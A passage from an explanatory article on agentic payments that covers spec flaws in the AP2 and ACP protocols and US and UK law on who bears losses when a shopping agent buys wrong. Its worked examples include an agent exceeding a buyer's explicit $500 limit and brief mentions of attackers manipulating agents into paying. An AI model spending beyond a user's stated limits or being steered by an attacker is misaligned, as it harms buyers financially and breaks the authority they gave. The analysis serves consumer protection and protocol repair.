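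In some circumstances, AP2's software kit could accept a different merchant from the one the buyer had named, a finding that applies directly to the shoe example. Requiring a verified identifier for every merchant would fix this. A developer using the kit can also leave out the check that ties a payment to the final checkout. The researchers would make that check compulsory before anyone issues a token.

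In ACP, one of the two interfaces doesn't require the identifier that prevents a repeated request from causing a second charge. The researchers would make this identifier mandatory and tie the result of any extra identity check to the checkout it was for.

For each flaw, Jiang and colleagues added the missing rule to their model and confirmed that the problem disappeared while normal purchases still worked, which is good evidence that the flaws can be fixed. The findings concern specifications and models, and a real deployment may have further checks, so they aren't evidence that criminals can exploit the flaws today. The totals, five findings for ACP and ten for AP2, also don't show that ACP is safer, because they depend on which questions the researchers asked.

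Better specifications can fix most of the problems Jiang and colleagues found. The camera problem is harder to fix because the harm occurs before there is anything to verify. Displaying the limits more clearly should help, but only if the buyer reads them.

### What the record is still good for

AP2's designers have a reasonable reply to much of this. They allowed for an agent that chooses badly, and they claim that the signed limits cap the damage when it does. If the checks work, a manipulated agent with the shoe mandate can at worst buy an approved product from the named shop for $120. This is far better than giving an agent a card number. But a loose mandate allows more damage, and the buyer in the camera demonstration had approved one.

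They also argue, more convincingly, that the mandates and receipts provide evidence in a dispute. If the buyer paid $125, the record shows that the credential provider should have refused. If the shop sent a different product from the one in its signed checkout, the shop is at fault. If the codes match and the shoes are still wrong, the dispute is mostly between the buyer and the agent provider, over whether she asked for the wrong thing or the agent misunderstood her. Without a mandate, nobody could easily tell these cases apart. Who then bears the loss depends on the card networks' rules and the law.

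The record alone can't settle that last argument, because neither mandate has a field for her original request. Leaving it out has a privacy benefit, since AP2 aims to protect what people say to their agents. The agent provider may still have the conversation, but it would be producing evidence in a dispute about its own mistake.

Her bank may also struggle to get the record. The Payment Mandate, which the card network may hold, lists the amount and the payee but not the shoes. The shoes are listed in the Checkout Mandate, which only the shop and the shopping agent are expected to have. AP2 says an automatic way to retrieve it would be very useful, but version 0.2 doesn't provide one.

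## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

A woman tells her shopping agent to book a flight for no more than $500. It finds a seat for $480, adds a checked bag for $40 and pays $520.

An agent can follow every instruction and still buy a ticket the traveller can't use. In an example from *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client note by the law firm Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that leaves the passenger only one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags.

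The issuer sees only an amount and a merchant's name, so the two women's disputes may look much like cases of theft or regret, even though no thief was involved and neither woman simply changed her mind.

| What happened | Example | Where the loss probably falls in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the card details | A thief books a flight | The issuer or the merchant, apart from a small capped sum |
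| The agent broke an explicit limit | The $520 flight | The buyer, if she used a debit card; open to argument with a credit card |
| The agent obeyed the words but missed the point | One hour to clear customs | The buyer, unless the agent provider or the airline agrees to pay |
| The buyer regrets the purchase | A coat she no longer likes | The buyer, or the merchant if her chargeback succeeds |

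### The $520 flight on a debit card

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards, and Regulation E sets out the detailed rules. When a thief uses a buyer's card, the buyer loses at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days of her statement. After that, there is no cap on further losses. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised. The card networks have also voluntarily promised that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions.

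These protections may not help with the $520 flight. Regulation E does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her "access device", meaning her card or another way into her account, unless she had told the bank that the person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable when someone she gave it to, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds what she allowed. If an agent counts as such a person, she is liable for its overspending.

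She probably wouldn't win a refund by arguing that software isn't a person under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The agent provider is an organisation, and a court could find that she gave the card to the provider. Or the court could treat the agent as her tool, in which case she made the payment herself. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Perplexity's browser, though under a hacking law. The bank could refuse a refund in either case.

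Her better argument is that she warned the bank. If the bank had received an AP2 mandate with a $500 limit, she could say it knew the agent had no authority to spend more. But the exception ends when a consumer gives notice that payments by that person are "no longer authorized". That phrase describes withdrawing permission rather than limiting it, so a judge would have to read it generously to accept her argument.

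If a thief steals card details from the agent provider, the ordinary caps on the buyer's liability should apply, because the buyer gave the details to the provider and not to the thief. It is harder to say who pays if an attacker tricks the agent into making the payment.

### The same flight on a credit card

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

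The agent had actual authority to spend $500. Whether it had apparent authority to spend $520 depends on what the buyer's conduct could reasonably lead others to believe. The airline received valid card details and had no reason to suspect a limit. Goodwin calls the standard broad and thinks it arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

AP2 slightly strengthens this argument for the bank. It doesn't show the seller the price limit, so the seller has no reason to doubt the agent's authority. An airline that had seen the $500 limit could hardly claim it was misled.

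She also can't take the flight and then call the payment unauthorised, because she would have benefited from it. Courts can interpret "benefit" broadly. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He could not claim unauthorised use, even though a third person may have run up the charges.

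Regulation Z also lets a credit cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E has no such rule, so a debit cardholder depends on the card network's chargeback rules.

Even this route looks weak for the $520 flight. The airline is ready to provide exactly what it sold, and under Regulation Z acceptance by the consumer's "designee" also counts, which might include acceptance by her agent. A dispute over shoes would be easier, because under state sales law a buyer generally accepts goods only after a reasonable chance to inspect them. If she sends the wrong pair straight back, her claim that she never accepted them is more plausible.

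Her quickest remedy may come from airline rules rather than payment law. US airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation for that long, if the customer books at least a week before departure. She could cancel the $520 ticket that evening if she booked directly with the airline and notices the price in time.

Her rights therefore depend on which card the agent used, and she may have let the agent choose. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, also warns that agents looking for lower prices may pay with newer methods such as stablecoins, which might offer less protection than either card.

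### Is any of this settled?

Goodwin calls the division of losses between buyer and bank "largely settled". In its view, people who give their payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless they have told the bank they've withdrawn permission or the bank has breached its own security procedures.

The Consumer Bankers Association is much less sure. In a white paper, it asks whether giving an agent access to an account triggers the Regulation E exception at all, and says it is "at best, unclear" whether permission to shop amounts to authority under Regulation Z. The paper followed a two-day symposium in autumn 2025 with banks, merchants, AI developers, regulators and consumer advocates.

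Goodwin has the better argument on debit cards, at least when the buyer hands over her card number and the agent overspends, because the commentary on family members and co-workers is hard to dispute. On credit cards, the association's doubts seem justified, and Goodwin partly concedes the point by writing "arguably". The association's view is also somewhat more credible because it goes against the interests of its members, who would gain if the law clearly made customers responsible.

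Some banks have tried to make customers responsible through their contracts. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's online banking terms make customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, even when the agents make mistakes, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that other large US banks have told customers they bear the risk if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

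A contract can't remove the protections in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because the Act doesn't let consumers waive them. For an agent's own mistakes, the new terms may do little more than repeat the existing exception. They look more open to legal challenge in cases of hacking, where a customer may still have a legal right to a refund. In December, regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

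### One hour to clear customs

The traveller with the tight connection has a weaker case against her bank, because she had allowed the agent to buy a ticket like this one at this price. She can argue that every request for a flight implies that the passenger must be able to make the journey. That is a fair reading of what she meant, but her bank and the airline could not have known whether she was willing to risk missing the connection.

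Her real dispute is with the agent provider. Goodwin says the statutes don't cover this, so courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. AP2's mandates would not help much because they don't include her original request.

A human travel agent would have owed her certain duties, including care and loyalty. The standard legal definition of an agent requires a person who agrees to act for another, and people at the bankers' symposium debated whether software can qualify. PYMNTS reports that courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor and will look instead at the company or individual that deployed it. In a discrimination case against the software company Workday, a court let claims proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday could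 face liability directly. A traveller might try a similar argument against an agent provider, but hiring law is very different from the law that covers buying plane tickets.

She might also claim that the product was defective, that the provider was careless or that it broke its contract. Product liability is a poor fit, because in most states it does not cover purely financial losses. Her contract is the terms of service, which the provider wrote. A claim of deception would be stronger if the agent had chosen the flight because an airline paid the provider a commission that the provider did not disclose.

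Even a good claim may not be worth bringing, because lawyers cost more than most plane tickets and many online services require customers to use arbitration, which prevents them from suing as a group. People at the symposium doubted that consumers would bring many small claims against agent providers. Without a cheaper way to complain, the traveller will probably bear the loss regardless of who is legally liable.

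### How Britain would handle the two flights

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which implemented an EU directive, liability depends first on whether the payer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she did not, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, though she may have to bear up to £35 of the loss (€50 under the EU directive) if someone misused her card. The regulations have no direct equivalent of the US exception for a consumer who hands over her card.

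She can lose this protection through fraud or gross negligence, and she must take reasonable steps to keep her security credentials safe. A bank might consider giving an agent her password grossly negligent. But if the law required the bank to check her identity, for example with a code or fingerprint, and the bank didn't, she is not liable unless she acted fraudulently.

This may leave a British buyer better off in a case like the $520 flight. If her bank had shown her a limit of £500 and then paid £520, it would struggle to prove that she had consented. If the agent just had her card details, the result would depend on what she had agreed with the bank and how the bank checked the payment.

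The customs flight would be a difficult case in Britain too, because the airline didn't mislead the customer or break its contract. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 lets credit cardholders claim against the card issuer only on those grounds, for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

### Who has to check the instruction?

Stopping the $520 payment would be better than disputing it afterwards. The agent provider is best placed to stop it because it sees both the buyer's instruction and the order. The issuer could also refuse the payment, but only if somebody has told it the limit.

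Visa's rules put this duty on the agent provider. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, a provider must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what she allowed, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that let the $520 payment through would seem to have failed to enforce the limit.

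But these rules govern how providers behave, and a buyer does not automatically get her money back when a provider breaks them. Goodwin says that following the rules will probably protect a company from network fines, but not from customers who claim that it broke its contract or went beyond the authority they gave it.

Goodwin recommends that providers also ask for approval when the merchant or amount is unusual, and warn users about bad terms before buying. It considers a voice prompt or a ticked box an inadequate record. It admits that asking users to review the terms before every purchase would make the product less attractive. But a warning about short connections would take the traveller only a few seconds to read.

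Mastercard's nearest equivalents are Agent Pay's registration checks and Verifiable Intent, its record of the buyer's instructions. Fortune asked the company who would be responsible if an agent made an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase. Mastercard cited Verifiable Intent, Sataua reported, and did not say who would pay for a purchase outside the buyer's instructions.

Mastercard also told Fortune that buyers would have the same protections as in an ordinary card purchase, but those may not cover a buyer whose own agent overspends. American Express has gone further. Its Agent Purchase Protection extends its safeguards to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can make this promise more easily than a network that relies on thousands of banks to issue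 them.

### Who should bear the loss?

The simplest answer is that the buyer pays. She chose the agent, gave it instructions and could have asked to approve the purchase. If somebody else always paid, she would have less reason to set sensible limits, and she might blame the agent when she had only changed her mind.

However, she can't inspect how the agent works, and she uses it so that she doesn't have to watch it. The rule about family members makes more sense for a nephew whose habits she knows. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 protections with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Making buyers pay for mistakes they couldn't prevent might discourage them from using agents.

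A New York enforcement attorney argued in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. Making the provider pay is the best answer for the $520 flight, because the provider knew the limit, could have enforced it with a simple check, and can spread the cost of occasional failures over millions of purchases.

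It works less well for the customs flight, where nobody broke an instruction and the two sides may disagree about what a sensible traveller would want. A provider that had to pay for every disappointing choice might ask its users to confirm everything. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home may have no provider to claim against.

Merchants often pay by default, through chargebacks. This arguably makes sense when the merchant can easily resell the item. Merchants also decide whether a sale is final, and a generous returns policy would prevent many disputes.

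But the merchant has usually done nothing wrong and can't see the instruction that the agent misread. Merchant Risk Council's *2026 the year of the AI agent buying spree* warns of a surge in chargebacks from honest mistakes, confused cardholders and regret. The bankers' white paper gives the example of an agent ordering 500 apples instead of five. Goodwin points out that merchants with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose their payment processor. It adds that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the agent provider, but small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. The shoe shop would probably have to absorb the loss or refuse agents.

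Issuers collect a fee on each purchase, have the money to make refunds and already have to prove that payments were authorised. If an issuer is told of a $500 limit and approves a $520 purchase anyway, it should pay. If it isn't told the limit, it is no more likely than the airline to spot the mistake, and automatic refunds would invite false claims.

Large banks have responded by restricting agents' access to customers' accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, and that JPMorgan Chase says it will block them too. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. These restrictions apply to bank account access, so they don't necessarily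 stop an agent from paying a shop with a card token.

The worry about liability is reasonable. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes customers giving their passwords to agents that their banks haven't vetted. But the banks have another reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and agents could move that money to accounts that do. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year.

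### What regulators have said

US regulators have not yet said clearly who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In June, New York's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, said her department wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as more people use AI, according to *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026).

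That month Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, questioned whether the law was ready for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

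The Consumer Bankers Association did not expect federal law to change soon, since the Trump administration wanted AI to flourish. It suggested that the industry consider private rules binding everyone involved, including AI developers and merchants. The card networks created much of today's cardholder protection through private rules, but those rules apply to agent providers only when the agent pays by card. Courts may have to settle disputes those rules don't cover, and financial services lawyers already expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.
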